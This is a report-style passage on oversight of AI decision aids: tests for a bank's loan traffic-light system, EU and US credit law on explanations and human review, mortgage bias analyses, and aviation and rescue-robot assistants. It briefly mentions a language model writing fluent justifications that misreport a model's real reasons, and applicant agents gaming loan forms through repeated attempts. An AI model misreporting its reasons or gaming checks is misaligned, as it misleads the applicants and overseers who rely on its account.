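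Mills describes the human role with the same five terms, from operator to observer, that Feng, McDonald and Zhang use for AI agents. Today's analyst is close to an operator, who does the work using software as a tool. If an agent collected the severance agreement, worked out the monthly balance and prepared an approval, the analyst would become an approver. The analyst would then need to see which documents the agent had requested and which it had ignored, as well as the final figures. Approval prompts have worked poorly in software work, which suggests that the bank should also plant errors in some of the agent's files to see whether analysts catch them.

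Applicants may use their own agents. The FCA's consumer survey for the review found that people mostly use AI to summarise, explain and compare financial information, and are less willing to use it as it becomes more autonomous. If applicants do let agents fill in loan forms, the gaming problem could return on a larger scale, because an agent could try many versions of an application until one passed. The bank could limit repeated attempts and check the figures against documents, while still letting people correct honest mistakes.

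### A test for each combination

The table applies the eight combinations of component and team to this loan. The numbers are illustrative, and a bank would have to set its own based on how much harm each kind of error does.

| Combination | What it requires here | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Component, observability | The advisor's screen shows the inputs behind the light and marks any that look missing | Testers remove one input from each of 40 dummy files, and advisors identify it in at least 36 |
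| Component, predictability | The same circumstances lead to the same light, whoever fills in the form | Twenty people each enter the same five sets of circumstances, and at least 95 of the 100 entries get the intended light |
| Component, explainability | The system names the rule and the figure that caused a red light | In 50 dummy refusals, changing the named figure stops the named rule from applying every time |
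| Component, directability | A corrected input updates the light and stays corrected | Staff correct 50 dummy files, and all 50 show the right figure and light the next day |
| Team, observability | The analyst learns what the advisor knows but the form cannot record | Actors tell advisors one unusual fact in each of 20 applications, and it reaches the analyst in at least 18 |
| Team, predictability | Different analysts treat similar cases alike | Two analysts separately assess 50 past files without seeing the light, and agree on at least 45 |
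| Team, explainability | Applicants can tell from the letter, and from the advisor's answers, when the bank has made a mistake | Volunteers receive letters with wrong inputs, overweighted facts or missing facts and can question an advisor, and at least 80% challenge each kind of error |
| Team, directability | Staff overrule wrong lights and leave right ones alone | Testers plant 20 wrong lights among 100 dummy files, and overrides raise accuracy for men and women, and for citizens and foreigners |

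## Credit assessment under law, supervision and public scrutiny

A bank could pass all eight of these tests, and the public would still not know which groups it refuses most often or have any way to make it change. The four remaining combinations cover these gaps at the level of society. The table is again illustrative, and no single law imposes everything in it.

| Society-level requirement | What the public needs | Duty on the lender | Duty on the model |
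|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | To see who gets credit, and on what terms | Report refusals and prices for each group | Store every recommendation with its inputs, its version and the final decision |
| Predictability | To anticipate how a new model or a recession would change refusals | Test changes before use and announce the large ones | Run old and new versions on the same past applications |
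| Explainability | A justification for the facts the lender uses and the errors it accepts | Defend each input and the pass mark | Show what each input adds to accuracy and to gaps between groups |
| Directability | A way to make the lender change or stop | Respond to findings by a deadline and keep a fallback | Keep working when staff remove an input |

Lending law mostly gives rights to individual applicants. These rights help the public indirectly, when a complaint reaches a court or regulator that can change how a lender treats all applicants. Rules that make the overall pattern of refusals public are rarer, and the best-known example covers only American mortgages.

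Of the four requirements, predictability gets the least attention. Banks in the EU that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements must get a supervisor's permission before materially changing those models. This lets the supervisor anticipate the effects of a change, but the public usually learns nothing about it.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people extra rights to ask for a person to intervene and to contest the result when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. In Germany, applicants could be left without these rights because the bank could say its staff had made the decision, while the credit bureau Schufa could say it had only supplied a score.

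The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The judgment gives no figure for "strongly". A bank that refuses 970 of every 1,000 applicants with poor scores would find it hard to argue that its staff decide independently. It would have a much better case if its analysts approved 400 of the 1,000, but it would need records of scores and final decisions to prove it.

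A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned what an applicant must be told. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as financially unreliable. According to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, the Court confirmed that the GDPR contains a genuine right to an explanation. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that produced her result, in a form she can understand.

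The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the applicant how different data would have changed the result, might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

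### The new right to human review

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, is easier to invoke because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The if-then rules behind the German traffic light would count as automated processing, although the banks do not regard them as AI.

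An applicant can then ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also give their view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must say so without delay and, if it used automated processing, tell the applicant about these rights and how to contest the decision.

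Other parts of the same article would help the applicant who had severance pay but a recorded income of zero. Lenders may consider "other sources of repayment" and financial assets as well as income, and must verify the information where necessary. They may not rely only on credit history or take information from social networks. They must also document their procedures and the information they used, which gives a supervisor a record to inspect.

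The directive has two weaknesses as a tool for the public. The lender reviews its own decision, so a second employee may repeat the first one's mistake. The article also does not require lenders to publish refusal rates for different groups.

The rules should have applied across the EU from 20 November 2026, but a directive takes effect through national law. Austria implemented it with a new Consumer Credit Act, according to the Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), and Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026* confirms that new rules took effect in Germany on 20 November. Spain was late, and in October, with the new guarantees for borrowers not yet in force there, the European Commission gave it two months to act (Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo*, 2026). Ireland had not published its law by May, according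 to the law firm A&L Goodbody. Until a country passes such a law, applicants generally cannot enforce the directive against a private bank.

### Credit models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services* reports that draft guidelines from 2026 apply this classification regardless of a system's other functions. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include managing risks, checking training data, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. These measures would help a bank meet its component and team requirements, and give regulators evidence about the society-level ones.

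Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Consumer credit directive | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| High-risk duties for credit models | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for models already in use by then | When the design changes significantly |

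The exemption in the last row could lead a bank with an old model to put off a major correction, because the correction would bring the model under the new duties. The exemption does make the old model's behaviour easier to predict, but this does little for applicants if the model is consistently wrong.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for discrimination. The directive bans lenders from using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, in an assessment. The amended AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, under strict safeguards and only if other data would not suffice. It does not require banks that merely use a model to test it for bias. Gender and nationality do not count as sensitive data, so a lender does not need the exception to check for the kinds of bias that Gaudeul and colleagues found among bank staff.

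### Whether the Act's own right covers credit

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Górski states that it is "not applicable in the case of credit scoring" because other EU laws take precedence under paragraph 3, and treats the directive as the central provision instead.

Paragraph 3 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* applies the right to an explanation "only to the extent that" EU law does not otherwise provide it. Article 86 is therefore a fallback, and whether it applies depends on the loan. The directive does not cover mortgages, for example.

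| Refused application | Directive | GDPR explanation | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan of €9,000, assessed partly by an AI model | Yes | Only if the score or refusal counts as an automated decision | No, because the directive provides the right |
| Mortgage, where the bank almost always follows the AI score | No | Yes | No, as far as the GDPR provides the right |
| Mortgage, where an analyst weighs the AI score against other evidence | No | Probably not | Probably yes |

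Górski is therefore right about most consumer loans but wrong about credit scoring as a whole. Others also treat the article as a fallback. BEUC says it does not apply where the GDPR already requires an explanation, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects it to have limited practical effect for a similar reason. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from the Austrian government, includes credit scoring among its examples of companies using AI in decisions.

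It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply to credit models. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, postpones only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in a postponed section. A lender could therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers could have postponed it but did not. The applicant's reading seems slightly stronger, but a court would have to settle the question.

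The Act's definition of AI also excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A mortgage applicant refused under simple if-then rules might therefore have no right under Article 86.

### Explanation or justification

Górski's main argument, which does not depend on this point, starts from an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. Mood or intuition may influence a judge's decision, but people expect the judge to justify it with the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not with a record of brain activity. Górski thinks banks should give refused borrowers the same kind of justification, whereas SHAP values and model weights describe only how the model reached its result.

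A Polish court may rely on an expert witness but cannot justify its judgment simply by saying that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal by pointing to a credit bureau's score. Górski finds support for this in the directive's wording, which covers the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic.

For the applicant with severance pay, an explanation might be "Your recorded income of €0 caused the red light." A justification would have to connect the facts to the rules: the bank may lend only if repayment is likely, it found no income, and it found no other source of repayment. The applicant can see from the justification which step is wrong. This fits the FCA experiment, in which people who read the algorithm's exact rule were worse at noticing that the algorithm had ignored a relevant fact.

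Separating the two is risky, however, because the more a justification resembles a lawyer's argument, the easier it is to leave out the real cause of a refusal. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications with the support of a layer of logical rules, but Pratama and Tseng's system has shown that fluent text can misreport the reasons for a model's decision.

Górski has evidence that technical explanations confuse people, but the studies the paper describes in most detail involved lawyers, including tax lawyers. No experiment in the paper compares justifications with explanations. Górski also cites Dutch and Austrian rulings that required only general information about how a model weighs its factors, but the Court of Justice has since required an explanation of the individual result. The best rule would probably require the bank to give the actual reasons for the result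 and then say why they justify a refusal.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American law has for decades required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score is not specific enough. The reasons must be ones the lender actually considered, which guards against persuasive but false justifications.

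The official commentary on Regulation B also gives lenders surprising freedom in choosing which reasons to give an applicant. A lender using a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The commentary allows other methods too. As with Shapley values, the choice of comparison can change the result, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give the same person different reasons.

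The lender also does not have to say how a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The applicant with severance pay might be told only "income", and would have no general right to a human review like the one in the EU directive. But Americans can dispute errors in a credit bureau's file, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

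The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, applied these duties to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot use a model that is too complex for the lender to give specific, accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot just tick the nearest item on a sample form if the real reason is something else. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a general retreat from guidance. The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

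Federal policy on unequal outcomes has changed more. A rule has a "disparate impact" if it treats everyone alike on paper but harms one group more without sufficient justification. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed amending Regulation B so that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer cover disparate impact. Mortgage applicants can also bring such claims under a separate housing law, as the Supreme Court has recognised since 2015.

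This matters particularly for models because they can produce a large gap between groups without anyone intending it, and individual refusal notices would not reveal the gap.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

States can still act, as Massachusetts did in July 2025, when its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, failed to test its models for unfair outcomes, and sent refusal notices with inaccurate reasons.

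A college's default rate may well help predict repayment. But a lender that uses it is judging applicants partly on whether other people repaid their debts, so two people with the same income, savings and payment history could get different results.

Scrutiny led to change in this case. Besides paying, Earnest agreed to adopt written policies for its models, test the models for unfair outcomes and report to the attorney general. But no court ruled on the allegations, and the settlement binds only Earnest. Other lenders can treat it as a warning, but it gives their applicants no new rights.

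### Mortgage data and The Markup's analysis

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most American mortgage lenders to report the applications they receive, and regulators publish much of the data. The records include each applicant's race, sex and income, the size of the loan, and the lender's decision. They come closer than any other credit data to society-level observability, because outsiders can compare lenders without asking permission.

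*The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021), by Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of the non-profit newsroom The Markup, analysed more than two million applications from 2019 for conventional home loans, which the government does not insure. It compared each other racial or ethnic group with similar white applicants, holding 17 factors constant, including income and debt.

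| Group | How much more likely lenders were to refuse them |
|---|---|
| Black | 80% |
| Native American | 70% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 50% |
| Latino | 40% |

These are relative figures. If lenders refused 5% of similar white applicants, an 80% increase would mean that they refused 9% of Black applicants.

The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association objected that the analysis left out government-backed loans and, more importantly, credit scores. Lenders report the scores to regulators, who withhold them from the public to protect privacy. The omission matters because refusal rates can differ by race even when lenders treat everyone with the same score alike. Suppose lenders refuse 5% of applicants with good scores and 20% of those with poor ones, whatever their race. If 20% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have poor scores, lenders would refuse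 8% of white applicants and 11% of Black applicants, making Black applicants about 38% more likely to be refused.

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, the Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo later used the confidential data to test this. They found that credit scores and other measures of risk explained most of the difference in refusals. They attributed at least part of the remaining gap of one to two percentage points to risks that the data did not record. This supports the lenders' objection and suggests that The Markup's figures greatly overstate how differently lenders treated equally risky applicants.

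Controlling for credit scores does not show that the system as a whole is fair, because it hides any unfairness in the scores themselves. The older scores used for most mortgages gave little or no weight to paying rent on time, which made it harder for people without previous loans to prove that they were reliable. The lenders addressed their own conduct, but the public may also want to know whether the inputs are justified.

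It is hard to trace any change to The Markup's analysis. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, did decide to count rent payments in its automated underwriting, but it announced the decision two weeks before the article appeared.

Mortgage data have had clearer effects when used by a body that can sue. In January 2023 City National Bank agreed to a settlement of more than $31 million, most of it for loan subsidies, after the US Justice Department accused it of avoiding Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles. The department's evidence included a comparison with other lenders, which received over six times as many applications from those areas. The case concerned where the bank sought customers, so it provides little evidence of whether the same data could expose a faulty model.

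### The Upstart monitorship

Most other American lenders have no such disclosure requirement, and Regulation B generally stops them from asking for an applicant's race, so outsiders need other ways to examine their lending. For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, requested quotes from Upstart, an online lending platform whose model considers education. The fictional applicants differed only in their college. A five-year loan of $30,000 would have cost a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, about $3,500 more than it would have cost a graduate of New York University.

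A few quotes for invented applicants showed that an applicant's college alone could change the price, but they cannot show how Upstart treated Black borrowers in general. The company disputed the findings, which drew questions from US senators. Upstart stopped using colleges' average test scores and adjusted how its model treated institutions that serve many minority students.

Upstart also agreed with the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It had to estimate applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, which makes small differences hard to measure. It found that Black applicants were approved less often, by a margin large enough to matter in practice, and looked for a model that would reduce this gap while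 predicting defaults about as well.

The two sides could not agree on whether such a model existed. Upstart rejected the alternative because it considered that model less accurate. The monitor thought that a small measured loss of accuracy might not be real, given the uncertainty in the measurements. Suppose that one model's borrowers default at a rate of 5.0% and the other's at 5.1%, each measured on a separate sample of 10,000 loans. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 0.6 percentage points, so these data would not be enough to tell whether the alternative was worse or equally good.

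The final report recorded this disagreement, and the monitor had no power to resolve it. After public criticism, Upstart had changed how its model used education, but it did not adopt the alternative model after a much more thorough investigation. A future agreement could avoid such a deadlock by setting in advance how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce a gap of a given size, how to measure both, and who decides when the result is unclear.

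## Aviation and emergency response

An airliner's crew may have less than half a minute between a warning and having to decide whether to continue the landing, whereas Upstart and its monitor had years to examine a lending model and argue about its flaws. The crew still need to see what an assistant has detected, predict how it will behave, know why it gave a warning, and stay in control. Because they have so little time, they have to learn how the assistant behaves before the flight and get most of the explanation afterwards.

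### An assistant for landing

The EU-funded SafeTeam project wrote *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology*, a design framework for aviation engineers who are not specialists in how people work with machines. Engineers first map the current work task by task, then redraw the map with the new assistant in it, and finally list what could go wrong with each new or changed task. The project aimed for 80% of the benefit of a full analysis at 20% of the cost, which is a rule of thumb rather than a measured result. Nobody had tested the final version when the project published it in 2023.

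The middle stage has seven design principles. Two correspond closely to observability and directability: people and machines should share their status and intentions, and people should be able to guide or override the machine. The other five are common goals, shared awareness of the situation, a suitable workload, mutual trust and shared ethical standards. Predictability has no principle of its own, although the framework describes it as a condition of joint activity. The trust principle partly covers it by requiring the system to perform consistently. The workload principle adds a consideration missing from the four requirements.

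One of SafeTeam's assistants warns pilots that their approach to the runway is becoming unstable. At 1,000 feet above the airfield, about three nautical miles out, an airliner should be on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. If it is not, the pilots should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) cites seven fatal accidents between 2009 and 2013 in which airliners ran off the runway after an unstable approach, killing 191 people.

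SafeTeam's *Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* draws on six workshops with pilots and other airline staff. The table groups its main demands under the four requirements.

| Requirement | What the design asks for |
|---|---|
| Observability | A clear warning before the aircraft reaches 1,000 feet, on an uncluttered display |
| Predictability | Behaviour that matches the manuals and training materials |
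| Explainability | The factors behind a warning during the flight, and a fuller account afterwards that covers the model's limits and uncertainty |
| Directability | Controls for adjusting or overriding the assistant, with every decision left to the pilots |

In the framework's risk analysis of the assistant, a false warning could make pilots go around unnecessarily, which carries its own risk, while a missed warning could make a dangerous approach look safe. The analysis also includes the risk of complacency in the pilot who monitors the instruments, and it recommends regular training and carefully chosen alert limits.

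#### The simulator test

Beller and colleagues tested a prototype with five airline pilots in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich. The pilots flew 24 approaches, eight of which were unstable, mostly because the aircraft was too fast. The prediction model produced two warnings, one right and one false, so it missed seven of the eight unstable approaches. The pilots went around once.

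The model had done much better on recorded flights, where it detected 53% of unstable approaches and 85% of its warnings were correct. Those flights used Airbus A320-family aircraft, while the simulator models a smaller jet. When the team recreated 88 unstable approaches from another airline in the simulator, the model detected only 21 (24%). Beller and colleagues could not tell whether the drop was due to the airline, the airport or the simulated aircraft. An airline would therefore need to test such a model on its own fleet before relying on a supplier's figures.

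On average, pilots rated their awareness of the situation at 9.6 out of 11 with the assistant on and 8.2 with it off. The difference was statistically significant, although the analysis included only four pilots. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly. The assistant gave only two warnings, so these are unlikely to explain the higher awareness. Pilots may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that all was well, which would be dangerous because the model misses most unstable approaches. Pilots went around in only one of eight unstable approaches, which is weak evidence for Beller and colleagues' conclusion that the results support the assistant's potential to make pilots go around when they should.

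The display showed only the word "STABILIZE", even though workshop participants had asked for the contributing factors. One pilot said it took three more seconds to work out which factor was meant. The same pilot worried that a false warning at a busy moment could lead pilots to search for a fault that did not exist while something else went out of limits.

Pilots also wanted the warning earlier. It came four miles from the runway, which at 150 knots leaves 24 seconds before the three-mile point. Another pilot suggested a warning at six miles, which would leave 72 seconds and a better chance of correcting the approach. The interview findings quote only two of the five pilots.

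The comments suggest that pilots need a one-word explanation, such as "speed", during the approach and can use the full account after landing. One pilot wanted to replay the data to find out what to practise. However, better explanations would not make up for a poor prediction model. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective*, note that more transparency can reduce trust when the AI becomes less reliable, and that this loss of trust may be justified.

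### Helping a startled pilot

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), written at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, is far more detailed than SafeTeam's seven principles, with 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to the organisation's readiness for the system. Aviation has traditionally learned such requirements from experience, including accidents. For example, a spate of accidents involving automation followed when computer screens replaced dials in cockpits. The paper argues that AI is developing too quickly for the industry to learn this way again.

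The paper applies its requirements to three prototypes. One is an assistant for a pilot who is flying alone and has been startled by a sudden event. Being startled can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. The assistant directs the pilot to the instruments that matter in the emergency, and the pilot remains in charge throughout.

For those 20 seconds, the pilot has full authority but is less able to use it. A startled pilot is unlikely to question a wrong cue, and there is no second pilot to notice it. Pilots would need to practise with the assistant beforehand, since nobody can learn an unfamiliar display while startled. Explaining each cue would probably hinder the pilot until they had recovered. A good test would startle pilots in a simulator, direct some of them to the wrong instrument, and measure how long they took to notice.

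The paper reports that the requirements worked for prototypes at different stages of development and that the design teams found them acceptable. The evidence so far concerns designers and does not show that pilots recover faster or make fewer mistakes.

The paper also excludes large language models because it says EU law rules them out for safety-critical systems. This overstates the AI Act, which sets conditions for high-risk uses but does not ban language models from them. A cockpit assistant built on a language model would need extra requirements to deal with invented answers.

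### The regulator's six levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by what they do and how much authority people keep. The table combines descriptions from SafeTeam and from Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues.

| Level | What the AI system does | Human authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps people gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps people decide | Full |
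| 2A (cooperation) | Makes decisions or acts, while a person oversees it and can override it | Full |
| 2B (collaboration) | Does the same, but shares authority with the person | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts under supervision | The person steps in when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts in ways that nobody can override | None |

SafeTeam's approach assistant is at level 1B. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the critical threshold lies between level 2A, where the system carries out tasks at the operator's request, and level 2B, where it can also take the initiative and negotiate. A 2B system would be unlike anything in today's civil cockpits.

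Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues give an example in which Level 3B makes sense, even though it seems to contradict directability. In their example, a system keeps an aircraft safe after people have lost the ability to oversee it. An unconscious pilot cannot use an override. Lending has no comparable emergency, because a bank can usually hold an application until someone is available.

Under EASA's guidance, developers have to do more than assign the system a level. They must list the people who will use it, with their roles and expected skills, record which tasks each person and the system will perform, and define the conditions in which the system may operate. A bank could apply much the same requirements to an AI income reader.

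Few aviation projects seem close to real collaboration. After a workshop with 20 people developing assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports, Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues concluded that current levels of automation are not sufficient for effective teaming.

### What air traffic controllers need explained

An air traffic controller handles several aircraft at once, so every message from an assistant takes attention away from them. A EUROCONTROL prototype for remotely operated airport towers takes over repetitive tasks and can carry out certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. The controller watches for anything unusual, such as an aircraft that fails to leave the runway.

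In workshops on a similar assistant for air traffic control, expert controllers helped establish which tasks it could take over, when tasks could pass between controller and assistant, how far ahead it should preview its actions, and how selective its explanations should be. The resulting design shows who is responsible for each task and what the assistant proposes to do, with a brief reason. The workshops provide evidence of what controllers would accept, but they did not measure whether explanations help controllers work faster or more safely.

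How long a controller can preview a proposal matters as much as the reason given for it. If the controller needs 8 seconds to notice a proposal and 10 seconds to check it against the other traffic, a 15-second preview would leave too little time to decide whether to veto it. A two-minute preview would leave plenty of time, but the traffic might change so much that the proposal no longer made sense. A short reason is therefore best given when the proposal appears, while a longer explanation can wait for a quiet period or a review after the shift.

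### Robots in search and rescue

Verhagen studied similar questions in simulated rescue and firefighting. In an online experiment that Verhagen and two colleagues also published separately in 2022, 72 people searched for victims with a virtual robot. The robot used one of four communication styles: staying silent, reporting what it was doing, reporting what it was doing and why, or adapting its messages to their relevance and the time pressure. Each participant did one task in which they and the robot depended on each other a lot and one in which they depended on each other less.

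| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Robot that communicated, against silent robot | More trust in the robot and better understanding of it, with no evidence of a higher workload |
| Robot that gave reasons, against robot that only reported its actions | More reliance on the robot, with no evidence of a higher workload |
| High interdependence, against low | Less trust, less reliance and worse team performance, but better situation awareness and a higher workload |

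When interdependence was high, only the robot that always gave reasons improved people's situation awareness compared with the silent robot. Situation awareness was also more strongly linked to team performance in that task. Giving reasons therefore seems most worthwhile when neither party can do much without the other. The increase in reliance is harder to judge, because relying more on a robot helps only when the robot is right.

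Another of Verhagen's experiments examined trust calibration, or how well a person's trust matches what the robot can do. It found initial evidence that the type of interdependence affects calibration, and suggested that people judge a robot more accurately when they act jointly with it. This is plausible because someone lifting rubble with a robot can see it fail, while someone searching another room has only its report to go on.

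#### Moral decisions in a fire

Firefighters also have to make moral decisions, such as whether to send a colleague into a burning building to look for a victim. Verhagen developed a way to measure whether a person has meaningful control over such decisions when a robot shares the work. The method focuses on tracing, the condition of meaningful control that concerns people's understanding. Researchers combine objective measures with people's own judgements, then ask them for the reasons behind the outcome, because a team can rescue everyone by luck.

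When Verhagen applied this method in an experiment, people preferred more involvement in moral decisions to greater autonomy for the agent. This supports keeping people involved, but it doesn't show that they decide well. The explanations that led people to take on more moral responsibility might also make someone feel responsible for a choice they had only a few seconds to influence. A fair test would vary the time available and check whether people changed any decisions.

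#### A robot that chooses where to go

Verhagen then designed TEAMS, a system for a firefighting robot. Firefighters usually steer such robots by watching a camera feed, which is of little use in thick smoke. With TEAMS, the robot proposes where to go next, explains why, and drives there itself. The operator only chooses the destination. This division of work is sensible because the operator is badly placed to help with the rest, which is also why IHMC's team automated balance in the disaster-robot competition.

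Some people tried the system in person, while others, including firefighting experts, judged it from video recordings. Viewers can say whether a robot's behaviour seems clear, but not whether they could manage the robot while exhausted and surrounded by smoke. Verhagen concluded that the system needed user training, better software and further refinement with users. The studies also paired one person with one agent. A real fire involves a whole crew, and an explanation that helps the robot's operator may never reach the firefighter inside the building.

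### How these settings differ from lending

| | Landing an airliner | Search and rescue | Consumer loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to about a minute | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for an officer, days if an analyst reviews the file |
| Who can override the system | The pilots | The robot's operator, if they know enough about the situation | An officer or analyst, within the bank's rules |
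| Whether errors show quickly | Sometimes at once, sometimes only in recorded flight data | An injury does, but a victim in a room marked as clear may not | Wrong approvals take months or years, and wrong refusals may never show |
| Whether affected people can appeal | No, though investigators can examine what happened | Not in time to help them | Often, through a complaint or a request for human review |

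How designers should meet the requirements depends most on how much time users have. A pilot cannot pause an approach to read an explanation, but a bank can hold an application for a day. The bank therefore has little excuse for giving its officers a one-word warning or too little time to override the system.

Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, which can hide the error and may teach pilots that continuing is fine. Airlines counter this by checking recorded flights against fixed limits, regardless of how the landing turned out. Lenders could similarly check whether a loan officer used the right income figure and considered the relevant facts, without waiting to see if the borrower repays.

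Passengers and trapped victims depend entirely on other people to notice a mistake in time, whereas a borrower who is refused a loan can at least challenge the decision. This dependence justifies stricter testing before anyone uses a cockpit or rescue system, and it makes investigators and trainers the main readers of any detailed explanation.
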